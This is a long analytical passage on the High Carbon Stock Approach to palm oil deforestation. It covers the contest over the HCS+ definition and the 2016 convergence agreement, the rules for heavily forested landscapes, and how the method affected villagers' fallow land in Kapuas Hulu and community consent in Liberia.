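The first row shows that clearing fell by more than nine-tenths after the pledges, but it fell almost as much where there was no pledge. The difference of about 0.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The companies mostly kept their promises, but Stigler and colleagues found no sign that the promises had reduced clearing.

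Stigler and colleagues suggest several reasons why clearing fell everywhere. By 2012, forest covered only about a tenth of the land in either group. Palm oil prices were low from 2018 to 2020, and the government had restricted new permits and the clearing of peat. The pledges may also have reduced clearing by growers who had not made one but feared losing customers. In that case, the second row understates how much clearing would have happened without pledges. They checked this with other comparison groups, but the results either agreed with the main finding or were inconclusive.

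The pledges might still matter if prices rose or the government relaxed its rules. The data end in 2020, so they can't show how companies with a pledge would behave if clearing forest became very profitable again.

The study by Stigler and colleagues does not directly test the High Carbon Stock Approach (HCSA) either. Many companies made pledges, and the study did not compare those that used the method with those that used another definition of forest or none. A direct test would follow patches that assessors had marked for conservation, along with similar patches on concessions that never used the method. The two groups would need to match in vegetation, soil, distance from roads and earlier rates of clearing. Researchers would also need to monitor the surrounding land, because a company or its neighbours might clear forest there instead.

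Such a test would be most useful in young regenerating forest on dry, fairly flat ground, where a company could grow oil palm profitably. Testing the swamp forest at PT Agrolestari Mandiri would show very little, since GAR was not going to plant it anyway.

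## Did the line hold when companies and governments pressed to move it?

Of the land the method protects, young regenerating forest on dry, fairly flat ground is the most costly for a company to leave uncleared. In 2014 several large palm oil companies that had not adopted the method sought their own definition of the forest that may not be cleared. The study they paid for, called HCS+, would have let them clear most of this young forest on certain conditions. In November 2016 they dropped HCS+ and accepted the original method. But the agreement did not cover regions that are almost entirely forested and have hardly any degraded land to plant.

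### "Once HCS has been defined"

In July 2014 Sime Darby, IOI, Kuala Lumpur Kepong (KLK), Musim Mas and Asian Agri published the *Sustainable Palm Oil Manifesto*. The five growers together produced more than 9 per cent of the world's palm oil, according to Musim Mas' *Palm oil industry comes together in groundbreaking sustainability initiative*. They promised not to develop HCS forest "once HCS has been defined", and to fund the research that would define it, which they expected to take six months in South-East Asia and a year in Africa.

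By then, GAR had been using a definition for more than three years. In *Capitalist Manifesto* (2014), Calen May-Tobin of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the growers had given themselves up to a year to keep clearing while they defined "something that has already been defined".

The Manifesto did put some limits on clearing in the meantime. The growers pledged to stay out of HCV areas and to follow an RSPO criterion on greenhouse gases, under which a new plantation had to gain at least as much carbon as it lost over one planting cycle. The calculation covered the whole development, including land left unplanted, so a company could offset carbon lost on one hectare with carbon gained on another. HCS+ later used much the same rule.

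May-Tobin also found exceptions to the commitments. The main text ruled out new planting on peat "regardless of depth", but the annex allowed planting on patches under 20 hectares, and on larger ones if an independent assessment justified it. Each signatory could choose "a reasonable time-frame". May-Tobin's other complaint, that companies could "unilaterally" decide how to carry out their commitments, is weaker, because the sentence it relies on comes at the end of a paragraph about suppliers who break RSPO rules and may concern only how to deal with those suppliers.

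The growers argued for a new definition on economic grounds. Musim Mas wanted thresholds that would not "stifle the economic development of nations". Under the Manifesto's research guidelines, HCS levels were to differ from place to place so that the line would not hamper "the development needs of fragile economies". The researchers were therefore supposed to consider a country's poverty as well as its vegetation.

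In September 2014 the five growers suspended clearing until the study was finished. Investors with more than $600 billion under management had asked them to do so a week earlier, according to Eco-Business' *Palm oil giants announce deforestation moratorium*. The suspension applied to "potential HCS areas", but the growers had not yet said what HCS forest was. Four campaign groups, writing in Eco-Business' *NGOs see clear next steps high carbon stock forests*, asked them to explain the term.

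### What HCS+ would have allowed

The researchers published a first draft in June 2015, a second in October and the final study in December. Raison (2015), in *HCS+*, set out the rules for the RSPO's annual conference in November. John Raison, who led the study, proposed three tests for land that a company wanted to plant:

- **Trees.** The company could not clear land with more than 75 tonnes of carbon per hectare above ground, which is about what a 30-year-old secondary forest holds.
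- **Soil.** It could not plant where the soil would lose more than 75 tC/ha over 25 years. This ruled out all peat and any soil with an organic layer more than 15 centimetres deep.
- **Carbon balance.** It could clear other land, including young forest, only if the concession as a whole was carbon neutral.

The table compares the two methods for land on mineral soil where the community has consented and there is no HCV area. The classes come from the carbon ranges in Module 4 of Toolkit 2.0, and the carbon changes are based on Raison's average of 30 tC/ha for oil palm.

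| Carbon above ground | High Carbon Stock Approach | HCS+ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tC/ha | Scrub; the company may plant | The company may plant, gaining about 5 tC/ha |
| 50 tC/ha | Young regenerating forest; considered for protection | The company may clear if it makes up the loss of about 20 tC/ha |
| 90 tC/ha | Low or medium density forest; considered for protection | No clearing |
| 160 tC/ha | High density forest; considered for protection | No clearing |

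The methods disagree only about the land with 50 tonnes. Module 4 gives young regenerating forest a range of 35 to 75 tC/ha, so the HCS+ threshold would have allowed clearing of almost exactly that one class. The hectare of twelve-year regrowth imagined earlier would have needed roughly another 18 years of growth before HCS+ protected it.

HCS+ was arguably stricter on soil. It would have ruled out clearing scrub on 20 centimetres of organic soil, although a layer that thin might not count as peat.

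Simon Lord, Sime Darby's head of sustainability, thought the two methods might give similar results in practice. He told Mongabay, in an article Eco-Business republished, that both allowed companies to clear small, isolated blocks of forest that were unlikely to survive. He had a point about small blocks, but HCS+ would also have let a company clear a large, well-connected block of young forest if carbon gains made up for the losses.

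### Balancing the carbon

Under HCS+, a company could make up for the carbon it lost by planting palms on land that held less carbon than a plantation, or by protecting forest that would go on absorbing carbon. The protected forest could be on another of the company's concessions in the same biogeographic region. The extra carbon had to result from active management and be verified, and the company would face penalties for falling short.

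Greenpeace objected most strongly to the credit for planting palms. It argued that in places like Sumatra and Kalimantan, a company could use the carbon gained on open land and scrub to justify clearing the last pieces of forest.

Greenpeace seems to have been right to worry, judging by the figures for PT Agrolestari Mandiri, the GAR concession described earlier. The concession had 1,079 hectares of young regenerating forest with an average of 54 tC/ha. Replacing all of it with palms averaging 30 tC/ha would lose about 26,000 tonnes of carbon. The concession also had 13,967 hectares of open land. If this land held 17 tC/ha, the average in the 2011 survey, planting it would gain about 182,000 tonnes, seven times the loss. The company would need to plant only about 2,000 hectares of the open land to offset the loss, so it could probably have found enough even after leaving out peat, HCV areas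 and villagers' farms.

This also weakens one of the better arguments for HCS+. Lord said that carbon neutrality would make companies look after their forests because they would need the carbon, whereas companies often gave up HCV areas when it suited them. That makes sense for a company with a lot of forest and little open land. At PT Agrolestari Mandiri, the palms alone would have achieved carbon neutrality, so the company would have had no carbon reason to protect any forest.

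Charlotte Opal of TFT doubted that the forest credits would work either. In Mongabay's *Sustainable Palm Oil Manifesto group's High Carbon Stock forests study would continue* (2015), she pointed out that companies faced legal obstacles to protecting forest even on their own concessions. She also asked how they would prove "additionality", meaning that the forest absorbed more carbon than it would have without their protection. Logged forest usually regrows if left alone, so a company should get credit only for the extra carbon absorbed because of its protection.

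Peat was a separate dispute. The October draft would have let companies plant patches under 20 hectares that had already been cleared and drained, on the grounds that this could reduce the high emissions from decay and repeated fires. May-Tobin replied that plantations on peat emit 18 to 22 tC/ha a year, or 450 to 550 over 25 years, far more than the study's limit of 75. She did not quite address the draft's comparison, which was between planting drained peat and leaving it to decay and burn. But planting was not the only way to reduce emissions, because a company could also block the drains and let the peat get wet again. Raison's November slides ruled out all peat and listed no exceptions.

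Jonathon Porritt, a British environmentalist who co-chaired the study's steering committee, acknowledged that HCS+ would not end deforestation. In *Latest chapter in the palm oil and deforestation saga* (2015), he called it a "net zero emissions" position and said that tonnes of carbon dioxide mattered more than "each and every hectare of forest". He argued that a ban on clearing would in effect stop new plantations, and that without them people would keep degrading the forest and moving into it illegally.

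This is a coherent position on climate change, and more consistent than the original method, which mixed carbon accounting with forest protection. But it differs from what the growers had promised. Their Manifesto committed them to "no deforestation", and Porritt himself wrote that new plantations must cause no deforestation of HCS forest. With the line at 75 tonnes, a company could have cleared thousands of hectares of young forest and still truthfully said it had kept that promise.

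Porritt's criticism of the buyers was harder to dismiss. He wrote that only half of the palm oil the RSPO certified as sustainable was sold as such, and that the companies buying it paid negligible premiums. Growers were bearing most of the cost of a stricter definition while their customers took credit for demanding it.

### Two meanings for the same promise

For about two years, companies used "HCS forest" to mean different things in their policies. Mighty Earth, an American campaign group, says that many of these policies footnoted their commitment to protect HCS forest, and that campaigners judged the whole policy by the method named in the footnote. A buyer who read only the main text could have mistaken two very different promises for the same one.

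Some companies were on both sides. Cargill and Wilmar helped found the original method's Steering Group in August 2014 (HCS Approach Steering Group, 2014). They also helped pay for the rival study, as did Unilever, according to *Uncertainty Prevails On What Really Constitutes High Carbon Stocks*, a notice from the Malaysian Palm Oil Council. Sime Darby was funding HCS+ while its subsidiary New Britain Palm Oil belonged to the Steering Group. Musim Mas supported both methods, and its sustainability director, Petra Meekers, did not say which one it would follow when Mongabay asked her about them.

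According to the Malaysian Palm Oil Board (MPOB), Greenpeace wanted Unilever, Nestlé and Procter & Gamble to "use their power in the market" to make suppliers stop clearing. Unilever responded more mildly, saying the Manifesto showed that the industry was "working towards one High Carbon Stock definition". That turned out to be correct, but it gave buyers no way to judge suppliers that were clearing young forest in the meantime.

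The confusion also made it harder to prove that a company had broken its promise. Suppose a Manifesto company cleared 100 hectares of regrowth holding 50 tC/ha, and a campaign group had satellite images of the clearing. In August 2014 the company could have answered that no one had defined HCS forest yet. In early 2015 it could have said that the land was not "potential" HCS forest. In 2016, if it was following HCS+, it could have promised to make up the carbon by the end of the planting cycle, in about 2041. GAR would have broken its promise by clearing the same land on any of these dates, unless the decision tree had allowed it.

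A carbon balance is much harder for outsiders to check than a boundary. If a company clears forest inside a boundary it has published, satellite images can show it within weeks. To show that a concession is not carbon neutral, a critic would need years of measurements from forests and plantations, possibly on several concessions, and the company would control access to most of those sites.

One accusation that did hurt a Manifesto company depended on neither definition. In 2016 the RSPO suspended IOI over allegations that three of its subsidiaries in Borneo had broken RSPO standards. Several customers, including Unilever, dropped the company, according to Sustainable Brands' *CPG Giants, NGOs, Traders Agree on Unifying Definition of 'No Deforestation'*. IOI was a founding member of the RSPO, so it could hardly claim that it had not promised to meet those standards.

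Mighty Earth says that some companies used the debate over the 75-tonne threshold as an excuse to delay protecting any forest. It gives no figure for how much forest they cleared as a result, but a company that wanted more time could keep clearing for as long as the debate lasted, whether or not it won.

### What each side gave up

Representatives of both camps began negotiating in October 2015, before the final HCS+ study was published. On 8 November 2016 they announced an agreement in Bangkok. The HCS Convergence Working Group's *HCS Convergence Process Concludes* (2016) lists 15 organisations that accepted the agreement, including all five Manifesto growers, GAR, Cargill, Wilmar, Unilever, Greenpeace and Forest Peoples Programme. They agreed to put the terms into the next edition of the original method's manual.

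On the main dispute, the group agreed that carbon estimates alone "should not be the primary basis" for defining HCS forest, according to the text reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Carbon Clause in Contracts*. Assessors would still use carbon to help draw the vegetation classes.

| Issue | HCS+ | Agreement and Toolkit 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as HCS forest | More than 75 tC/ha above ground | Vegetation class, with carbon as a guide |
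| Young regenerating forest | May be cleared if the carbon balances | HCS forest; the decision tree settles each patch |
| Carbon neutrality | A condition for every new plantation | Left for later work |
| Soils other than peat | Limit of 75 tC/ha lost over 25 years | Companies should consider them; no method chosen yet |
| Laser scanning | The standard way to map carbon | An accepted option |
| Social rules | Audits, social contracts and a welfare index | Stronger requirements, with more guidance to follow |

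The growers gave up the 75-tonne threshold and the right to clear young forest if they offset the carbon elsewhere. In return, the campaigners accepted laser scanning, a chapter on carbon, more attention to soil and stronger social requirements. Grant Rosoman of Greenpeace presented most of these concessions as improvements when Toolkit 2.0 came out in May 2017, according to Rainforest Action Network's *United coalition of industry and NGO actors release toolkit* (2017).

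The campaigners probably gave up very little in these concessions. Greenpeace had said in December 2015 that the two sides could immediately combine their work on laser scanning, soil carbon and social conditions. The agreement also promised a joint approach to decisions about young regenerating forest. But the 2015 decision tree, which the assessors used at PT Agrolestari Mandiri, already required a biodiversity check for high-risk patches with little older forest, and the 2017 tree does the same. The growers do not appear to have gained the right to clear any more young forest.

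The growers probably gave way because of their customers. May-Tobin pointed out that by October 2015, traders handling more than half of the world's palm oil trade had agreed to follow the original method. A grower that used HCS+ would have had trouble selling its oil to them. HCS+ had also been tested in the field only once, in Gabon, while companies had applied the original method to millions of hectares.

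IOI was the first Manifesto signatory to join the Steering Group after the agreement, according to HCSA's *New HCS Approach Steering Group members*, and KLK followed in October 2018. IOI, GAR, Wilmar and Sime Darby later left HCSA, according to Eco-Business' *Two more palm oil giants quit no-deforestation initiative HCSA*. Companies that left did not necessarily stop using its definition of forest.

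### Landscapes that are nearly all forest

The negotiators had limited the agreement to oil palm in "fragmented landscapes in moist tropical forest", according to the text reproduced in Law Insider's *Common Contracts*. These are places like Kalimantan, where plenty of degraded land lies between the remaining blocks of forest. On the day of the agreement, Sime Darby and Unilever both said that heavily forested regions still needed a solution.

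The method defines a high forest cover landscape as one with more than 80 per cent forest cover. If a company has a 20,000-hectare concession in such a landscape and 85 per cent of it is HCS forest, the company can plant at most 3,000 hectares, probably in scattered pieces. Much of that land is likely to be villagers' farmland, because farming is one of the main reasons land in a forest is open. At PT Agrolestari Mandiri, by comparison, the assessors marked 88 per cent of the concession for development.

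Governments and communities in these regions often want the plantations. Gabon, a heavily forested country in Central Africa, formed a joint venture in 2010 with the agricultural company Olam, which holds 60 per cent. Olam (2016) reports that the venture manages 110,983 hectares and has set aside more than half to protect HCV areas, riverbanks and wetlands. By October 2015 it had planted nearly 21,000 hectares, created over 4,000 rural jobs and built schools, clinics, housing and roads. These are the company's own claims, and some of the workers would presumably have earned a living in other ways. But a government facing high unemployment has good reason to want such a project, and may see a no-deforestation rule as a barrier to development.

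HCS+ offered such countries a little more leeway. Raison advised companies to look first for land with less carbon, and said the 75-tonne threshold should apply everywhere. But where most of the land was HCS forest, governments were to decide through regional planning how to meet their conservation and development goals, as long as the result was carbon neutral. He did not explain what should happen if a government's plan involved clearing forest above the threshold.

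Greenpeace said the Gabon field test, carried out with Olam, had already involved converting forest with more than 75 tC/ha. If so, the land was HCS forest under either definition.

In *Reducing Carbon Emissions from Forest Conversion for Oil Palm Agriculture in Gabon*, Burton and colleagues (2016) calculated what carbon neutrality would require on a 31,800-hectare concession. They estimated that converting 11,500 hectares of logged forest to oil palm would release about 1.5 million tonnes of carbon, or 130 tonnes per hectare. Set-aside forest could absorb that much over 25 years only if the company protected 2.6 hectares for each one it cleared, or 29,900 hectares in total. The concession would have only 20,300 hectares left after clearing, so the company would have to protect nearly 10,000 more elsewhere.

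Burton and colleagues found that Gabon could meet its palm oil production goals while largely avoiding high emissions if it planned carefully at the national level. They recommended a national carbon threshold together with a required ratio of protected to cleared forest. A government can plan this way because it decides where concessions go, whereas a company that already has a licence for 20,000 hectares of forest has to plan within that land.

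### The 2018 decision and its exception

The Steering Group spent 2017 considering whether to adapt the method for these landscapes. On 14 June 2018 it announced that it would not change the decision tree. HCSA (2018) explained that "sanctioned deforestation" there was incompatible with a no-deforestation commitment, and that keeping the tree unchanged would protect the method's credibility. The group would instead look for ways to develop these regions without industrial plantations, starting with pilot projects.

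This kept the definition consistent. If the same forest counted as HCS forest in Borneo but not in Gabon, the line would depend on how badly a company or government needed the land. A looser rule for heavily forested countries would also have allowed clearing in the places that still had the most forest.

The strongest objections came from places where people had already agreed to a plantation. The Steering Group acknowledged that some of the projects it was blocking had the free, prior and informed consent of the people with rights to the land. These people can refuse a plantation, but the company may have to turn them down even if they agree to one. They could reasonably ask why campaigners and foreign companies should have a veto over what happens on their own land. The Steering Group promised to help them find other ways to make a living, but that was less certain than a job with a company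 that was ready to hire them.

The rule may also push development towards less careful companies. Lord warned in 2015 that authorities in forested regions might "completely abandon" the method and cite national development instead. The Steering Group partly agreed. It expected that some development might happen anyway and said it would watch for "leakage", meaning clearing that moves elsewhere or to other companies. It also left open the possibility of reconsidering.

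The one exception was for "legacy cases", a strictly limited number of existing concessions in high forest cover landscapes. A company first had to stop clearing, and any clearing while it was applying would disqualify it. It then had to go through a due diligence review and apply the usual toolkit and decision tree. After that, its land use plan might allow it to convert some HCS forest, but only young regenerating forest, up to a maximum area set by the Steering Group and through a decision process agreed with the affected communities.

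The exception therefore covered the same class of forest that HCS+ would have opened to clearing, but it did not let a company earn the right to clear that forest by gaining carbon elsewhere. It also made the boundary between young regenerating forest and low density forest more important. The 2011 survey team had found the two hard to tell apart in satellite images, but this hardly mattered while the method protected both. In a legacy case, a company might be allowed to clear young regenerating forest but have to keep low density forest, so it would benefit if an analyst classed a doubtful stand as young.

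As with the 30 per cent test, the result of applying the 80 per cent limit can depend on where assessors draw the landscape's boundary. For a concession near the limit, that choice could decide whether the company may plant anything.

The RSPO faced the same problem when it added a no-deforestation rule to its certification standard in November 2018. It had spent much of the previous 18 months discussing countries and landscapes with high forest cover, but it adopted the rule before anyone had worked out how to apply it there. According to the RSPO, it set up a joint group with the HCSA to write separate guidance for these places. The group was to consider a shift to production by local communities, which would reduce poverty while conserving the forest.

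The legacy cases moved slowly too. The Steering Group had promised more information within 30 days of its June 2018 statement, and a task force was accepting applications until 30 June 2019, according to HCSA's *Call for Legacy Case Applications*. There seems to be no public record of how many companies applied, whether any qualified or how much young forest they were allowed to clear.

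## What happened to people whose farmland was classed as forest?

Much of the young regenerating forest that companies wanted to clear and plant, and campaigners wanted to keep, was farmland that villagers had left to recover. The families who owned it by custom often meant to clear it too, grow rice for a year or two and let the trees come back.

Golden Agri-Resources (GAR), Greenpeace and The Forest Trust (TFT) had designed the method without asking the families whose farmland it classed as forest. In January 2013 Greenpeace staff told Forest Peoples Programme that the design team lacked expertise in social science, and encouraged the organisation to look into the effects on villagers. The resulting study, Colchester, Jiwan and Kleden (2014), *Independent Review of the Social Impacts of Golden Agri Resources' Forest Conservation Policy*, examined the method's first pilot, in the Kapuas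 Hulu district of West Kalimantan.

### Losing both ends of a rotation

Dayak farmers in Kapuas Hulu later told Colchester, Anderson and colleagues how they rotate their fields (*How can 'Zero Deforestation' policies accommodate the rights and livelihoods of local communities*, 2016). The farmers estimated that an average family clears 0.3 to 0.6 hectares a year, crops it for one or two years, and then leaves it for six to ten years or more. Each family therefore needs up to six hectares in rotation, most of it regrowing at any one time.

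Suppose a family clears 0.6 hectares every year and returns to each plot after ten years, so it has ten plots, six hectares in total. Suppose also that regrowth on this soil starts to look like young forest after seven years.

| Years since clearing | Area | Class on the map | Status in the early method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 | 4.2 ha | Open land or scrub | Available for oil palm |
| 7 to 10 | 1.8 ha | Young regenerating forest | Considered for protection |

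The protected plots are the ones the family was about to clear, because their soil has had the longest rest. Without them, the family has 4.2 hectares left and must return to each plot after seven years. If the company then acquires half of that land, the family must return after three and a half years. Colchester and colleagues called this combined pressure a "double whammy". In the village of Menapar, where people had already given up land for rubber and oil palm, the rotation had dropped below five years and ferns were growing in some places where forest used to regrow.

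An analyst who maps a nine-year fallow as young forest is right that trees are growing there, but would be wrong to conclude that nobody is using the land. Visiting the plot may not correct that mistake. Cheyns and colleagues quote a villager from Moungue, in Cameroon, who said that fields left for six to ten years "may now look like forest, but that is our fallow".

The conflict extended beyond young regrowth to denser forest. Company staff in Kapuas Hulu said they had mapped some land as medium and high density forest that villagers considered reserve farmland for later generations. A more accurate boundary between scrub and young forest would not have helped there.

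Companies and campaign groups also disagreed about what people could still do in a protected area. Greenpeace told Colchester and colleagues that villagers could gather and hunt in HCS forest, and perhaps cut timber for their houses, but that farming, including shifting cultivation, was outside what it would call HCS forest. Some companies and campaign groups thought that communities should be free to carry on as before. In Kapuas Hulu, GAR's signs in its conservation areas forbade people even to collect plants, and resentful villagers smashed some of the signs.

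The 2014 review suggested measuring the average carbon of a whole rotation instead of classing each plot separately. This would have stopped the map from splitting up a family's land, but it could have opened all six hectares to oil palm. If regrowth gains carbon steadily and holds 60 tonnes per hectare when the family clears it, the average is about 30, which is below the original threshold of 35. Colchester and colleagues made a better proposal, to treat rotational farmland as land that meets a community's basic needs, the fifth High Conservation Value (HCV) category, and to keep it separate from HCS forest.

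### The pilot in Kapuas Hulu

In 2007, GAR's subsidiary PT Kartika Prima Cipta (PT KPC) received a provisional permit for about 20,000 hectares just south of a national park. Malay fishing families live there along the Kapuas river, and Dayak farmers live inland. By 2013 the company had acquired about 5,000 hectares from villagers and planted 2,800. The reviewers, from Forest Peoples Programme and the Indonesian group TuK Indonesia, interviewed people in every village in the concession in July and September that year.

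Villagers had given up land for roughly US$20 to US$50 a hectare, and many believed they would get it back after 30 years. Company staff understood that GAR could renew its lease for up to 120 years, after which the land would go to the state. None of the sellers the team interviewed had a copy of the agreement.

These deals began years before the pilot, but the method made their results worse. The company had promised 20 hectares of oil palm smallholdings for every 100 hectares that villagers surrendered. It later applied the 20 per cent only to the land it planted. Each hectare it set aside as peat, HCV area or HCS forest therefore reduced the area of smallholdings, and the expected total fell from about 1,000 hectares to about 600. People who had welcomed oil palm bore part of the burden of GAR's conservation policy, because they had already given up the land that was set aside and could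 now neither farm it nor share in a plantation on it.

In Menapar, people looked at the company's map and said every household had rights in an area marked as forest. They asked the visitors what carbon was. After a long explanation, an older woman said they did not want to lose more land to oil palm, "let alone for this 'carbon'".

The village of Kenabak Hulu had refused oil palm altogether. Its headman said visitors had offered to help guard the forest and promised smallholdings if the village surrendered it. He found this strange. "We have conserved these areas ourselves and now they want to take them," he said.

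Other villagers wanted more protection. In Suhaid, a river village where families depend on fishing, one resident asked for the remaining forest to stay as a buffer against pollution from the plantations.

The HCS map seems to have done limited harm by 2013. Few villagers had heard of it, and local staff said they had so far only put up signs and planted some seedlings, on land the company had already paid for. Forest Peoples Programme campaigns for land rights, and GAR disputed some of its findings, including that the plantation polluted the water. But GAR's own field staff confirmed the main complaint, and one said of the conservation rules, "It is like we are in collision with the rights of the community".

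### Why the village maps came late

In November 2011 GAR promised that villagers would map their own land, a process called participatory mapping, before it negotiated with any community. PT KPC had already begun acquiring land without such maps, and still had none when the reviewers arrived.

One result was a dispute between two villages. In 2009 the company bought plots from people in Mantan, but the plots lay inside the territory of Kerangas, a village that did not want to give up land for oil palm. The people of Kerangas protested and clearing stopped, but the company later resumed work and planted palms, some of which protesters pulled up. The disputed area was thought to be only 54 hectares, yet the dispute was still unsettled four years later. A map of the village boundaries would probably have prevented the dispute.

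TFT tried to produce the missing maps, but the villagers stopped it. They did not trust TFT, which was working for GAR. According to a Forest Peoples Programme representative whom Cheyns and colleagues interviewed, some of those who had refused oil palm feared that a map would in effect put them inside the concession. Local officials then blocked the work because they did not recognize the rights the villagers wanted to map.

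The officials changed their minds in late 2014 because of an unrelated new law, which required villages to submit boundary maps to qualify for development grants. TFT helped four villages make their maps. Colchester and colleagues found that these boundaries largely matched the customary ones, but the maps did not show what the company most needed to know, such as which land was fallow and where the graves and sacred forests were. One or two communities agreed to make fuller maps with independent groups.

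Refusing to be mapped was understandable, but a company that has only a vegetation map may well treat the village's land as empty. The secretary of Seberuang village, who wanted to make clear that the land was not empty, said, "We people who belong to the communities are not seen by the satellites."

### Liberia during the Ebola outbreak

The method's other early pilot was in Liberia, where GAR is the main investor in Golden Veroleum Liberia (GVL). GVL has a contract to grow oil palm on up to 260,000 hectares in the country's south-east for up to 98 years. This affects about 41,000 people, according to *The New Snake Oil?* (2015), an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness.

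Watt (2015) reported in the Guardian that GVL signed four agreements with communities between August and November 2014, during a severe Ebola outbreak in Liberia. Global Witness found that the company almost doubled the size of its plantation at this time. GVL held meetings with hundreds of people while the groups that usually supported them stayed at home to avoid infection. Powerful local officials watched over the meetings where landowners were asked to sign, and armed police attended at least one. Global Witness also documented assaults on people who objected, and arbitrary arrests.

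The agreements offered roads, jobs, access to education and rent for the land, but the New York Times (2015) found that they set no timetable and did not specify the number of jobs. Many villagers who could not read had approved them with a thumbprint.

GVL denied any part in the intimidation and said that its work during the worst months of the outbreak followed a long-term plan. It told MyJoyOnline that it had only signed agreements that already existed, and Mongabay (2015) reported its claim that communities wanted the company there. Both claims could be true, but even if the terms were already settled before the outbreak, the signing was the villagers' last chance to change their minds, and people who could not read the document had to decide without their usual advisers.

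TFT had helped GVL design its consent procedure but left before these agreements. One of TFT's forest engineers told Cheyns and colleagues that signing over so much land during Ebola "does not seem super clean", though he did not know all the details. GVL had also carried out an HCS assessment, so a company could evidently map its forest by this method and still face serious accusations about how it obtained the surrounding land.

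The conflict continued after 2015. Global Witness later accused GVL of bulldozing religious sites while protected by armed police. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's case history includes the company's replies and the story of a Liberian lawyer who fought the palm oil industry, had to flee the country and later won the Goldman Environmental Prize.

### What changed in the rules

Forest Peoples Programme joined the Steering Group, and its senior policy adviser, Marcus Colchester, helped to edit the group's first full manual in 2015. The manual has a chapter on consent and states that local communities "must be integrated into the process from the beginning".

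Toolkit 2.0 went further in 2017. Under its rules, villagers map their own land, and assessors lay that map over the vegetation map. As Cheyns and colleagues quote the rule, community land is "excluded from being categorised as HCS forest and from plantation development" unless the community negotiates a different status. If a community refuses consent, the company should leave the land out of both its plantation and its conservation plans.

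Under the 2012 rules, the hectare of twelve-year regrowth imagined earlier would have been classed as young regenerating forest, whatever the family intended to do with it. Under the 2017 rules, if the village map shows it as the family's fallow, it is not HCS forest, but it can't be used for oil palm unless the village agrees. The same trees on unclaimed land would still be HCS forest. GAR, Greenpeace and TFT had set out to define forest by what grows on the land, but the method now also depends on who uses it, as the UN's definition does.

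Villagers still have no part in drawing the vegetation map itself. A TFT project manager told Cheyns and colleagues in 2015 that this was technical work and that local people "just need to know what is going on". Cheyns and colleagues point out that researchers elsewhere have combined local knowledge of vegetation with satellite images.

The rules also call for an estimate of how much land a community will need in future, which is very hard to make. One company told Colchester and colleagues that it allowed 6.25 hectares per family. Kerangas has 112 families and about 2,910 hectares, or 26 hectares per family. At the company's rate, the village would need only 700 hectares and have more than 2,200 to spare, but its people said they were already short of land. A family may need six hectares for rice alone, and the villagers also use their land for rubber, hunting, gathering and drinking water.

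However, each family has 26 hectares but may need more or less, and Colchester and colleagues present their own estimate of 25 as a rough guide. Nobody can confidently predict how many of the children will stay in the village or what they will want to grow. Toolkit 2.0 also allows the parties to consider incentives for farming less land more intensively, so the estimate of need is open to negotiation.

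One company had told Colchester and colleagues that it was hard to see why communities would accept the method, since it limited their choices and brought them no apparent direct benefit. To address this, the 2017 rules introduced a package of incentives that can include jobs, a share of profits, payments for keeping forest, or secure rights to the land. The incentives also matter for the forest, because earlier field studies by Forest Peoples Programme had found that villagers who lost too much farmland to plantations moved into the conservation areas. Nearly everyone in its later survey doubted that companies could keep villagers out without consent and compensation.

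In 2017 the High Carbon Stock Approach also adopted 14 "Social Requirements". Its *Pilot Implementation of HCSA SR13* sets out the thirteenth, which covers plantations that are already operating. A company that changes land use there must assess the effects and negotiate with local people so that "their rights, livelihoods, food security and cultural values are assured". This rule would have required PT KPC to negotiate before its conservation areas shrank the smallholdings.

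### Can a family's land be traded?

Cheyns and colleagues accept that the new rules made more of the villagers' land visible, but they object to what happens when the village map overlaps the forest map and the parties negotiate. They interviewed 13 people from Greenpeace, TFT, GVL, GAR and Forest Peoples Programme between 2013 and 2016, and studied the manuals and reports.

They draw on the French sociologist Laurent Thévenot, who distinguishes several ways people settle differences. People can appeal to an idea of the common good, bargain over their interests, or start from a shared attachment to a place. To bargain, each side has to describe what it wants in a way that lets the other side make an offer. This is hard for someone who values a place because their family has lived and worked there, since another place of the same size would not replace it for them.

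Mapping is the first step in redefining land as an area with a function. Villagers who know their boundary by its streams and graves have to give coordinates. Dayak farmers, who measure a farm by its yield and the grain needed to sow it, have to give its size in hectares and say how many hectares they will need decades from now. Once the land is defined this way, the company can offer a substitute for it, such as a wage, a payment or a plot elsewhere. A Greenpeace representative described buffalo-farming schemes in Indonesia that were meant to "wean people off wild meat sources". Planners count both buffalo and wild pig as protein, but a hunter may not see them as equivalent.

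The Kapuas Hulu review gives an example of such a conversion going wrong. PT KPC paid villagers an agreed sum for land under the name *simpak beliung*, literally "axe chippings". Villagers took this as thanks for the labour of clearing the land, much like the customary payment for borrowing a neighbour's field, but the company treated it as compensation for giving up the land permanently.

Still, Cheyns and colleagues probably draw too sharp a line between attachment and interest. They interviewed no villagers and instead quoted them from Forest Peoples Programme reports, in which people talk about their ancestors and also bargain hard. The people of Mensusai rejected oil palm partly because it paid only about US$5 a day and the smallholdings came with a debt. "The problem is not the plantation of oil palm but who controls it," one said. In Mantan, where villagers admitted that their incomes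 had risen, people who learned that prices were negotiable began asking for two to four times as much. They seem to have minded negotiating without knowing the terms, rather than negotiating at all.

The stronger part of the critique is about power. A poor family with few other ways to earn money may accept an offer it would otherwise refuse, and in both pilots local officials sided with the company. The negotiation also starts from the assumption that the company will be there. The method helps decide which parts of a concession a company may plant, but not whether the government should have granted the concession.

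In 2015, Colchester and colleagues explained the method to villagers in Cameroon whose land lay in a planned concession. Most could not understand why anyone would discuss saving forest as part of a plan to clear it, and one respected older man said, "This makes no sense." The villagers thought the method might help if it kept the company off their land, but they assumed that accepting the method meant accepting the company.

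### Does the veto work?

Consent rules are the best answer to this critique, because they let a village refuse both the plantation and the conservation area without having to put a value on its land or estimate how many hectares its grandchildren will need.

Villages can keep their land out of a plantation company's lease by refusing, as three did in Kapuas Hulu. GAR's provisional permit there covered 20,311 hectares, but when it applied for the long-term lease in 2014, it asked for only 5,238 and left out the lands of those villages, Mensusai, Kerangas and Kenabak Hulu. This was important because under Indonesian law a long-term lease extinguishes any customary rights on the land it covers.

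Those villages formally had the right to refuse long before this, under the rules of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) and GAR's own 2011 policy, but it had given them little protection. People in Kenabak Hulu said that the company had come at least 50 times to persuade them, and that the sub-district head had told them it was useless to resist. GAR left their land out of its application after Forest Peoples Programme pressed it to.

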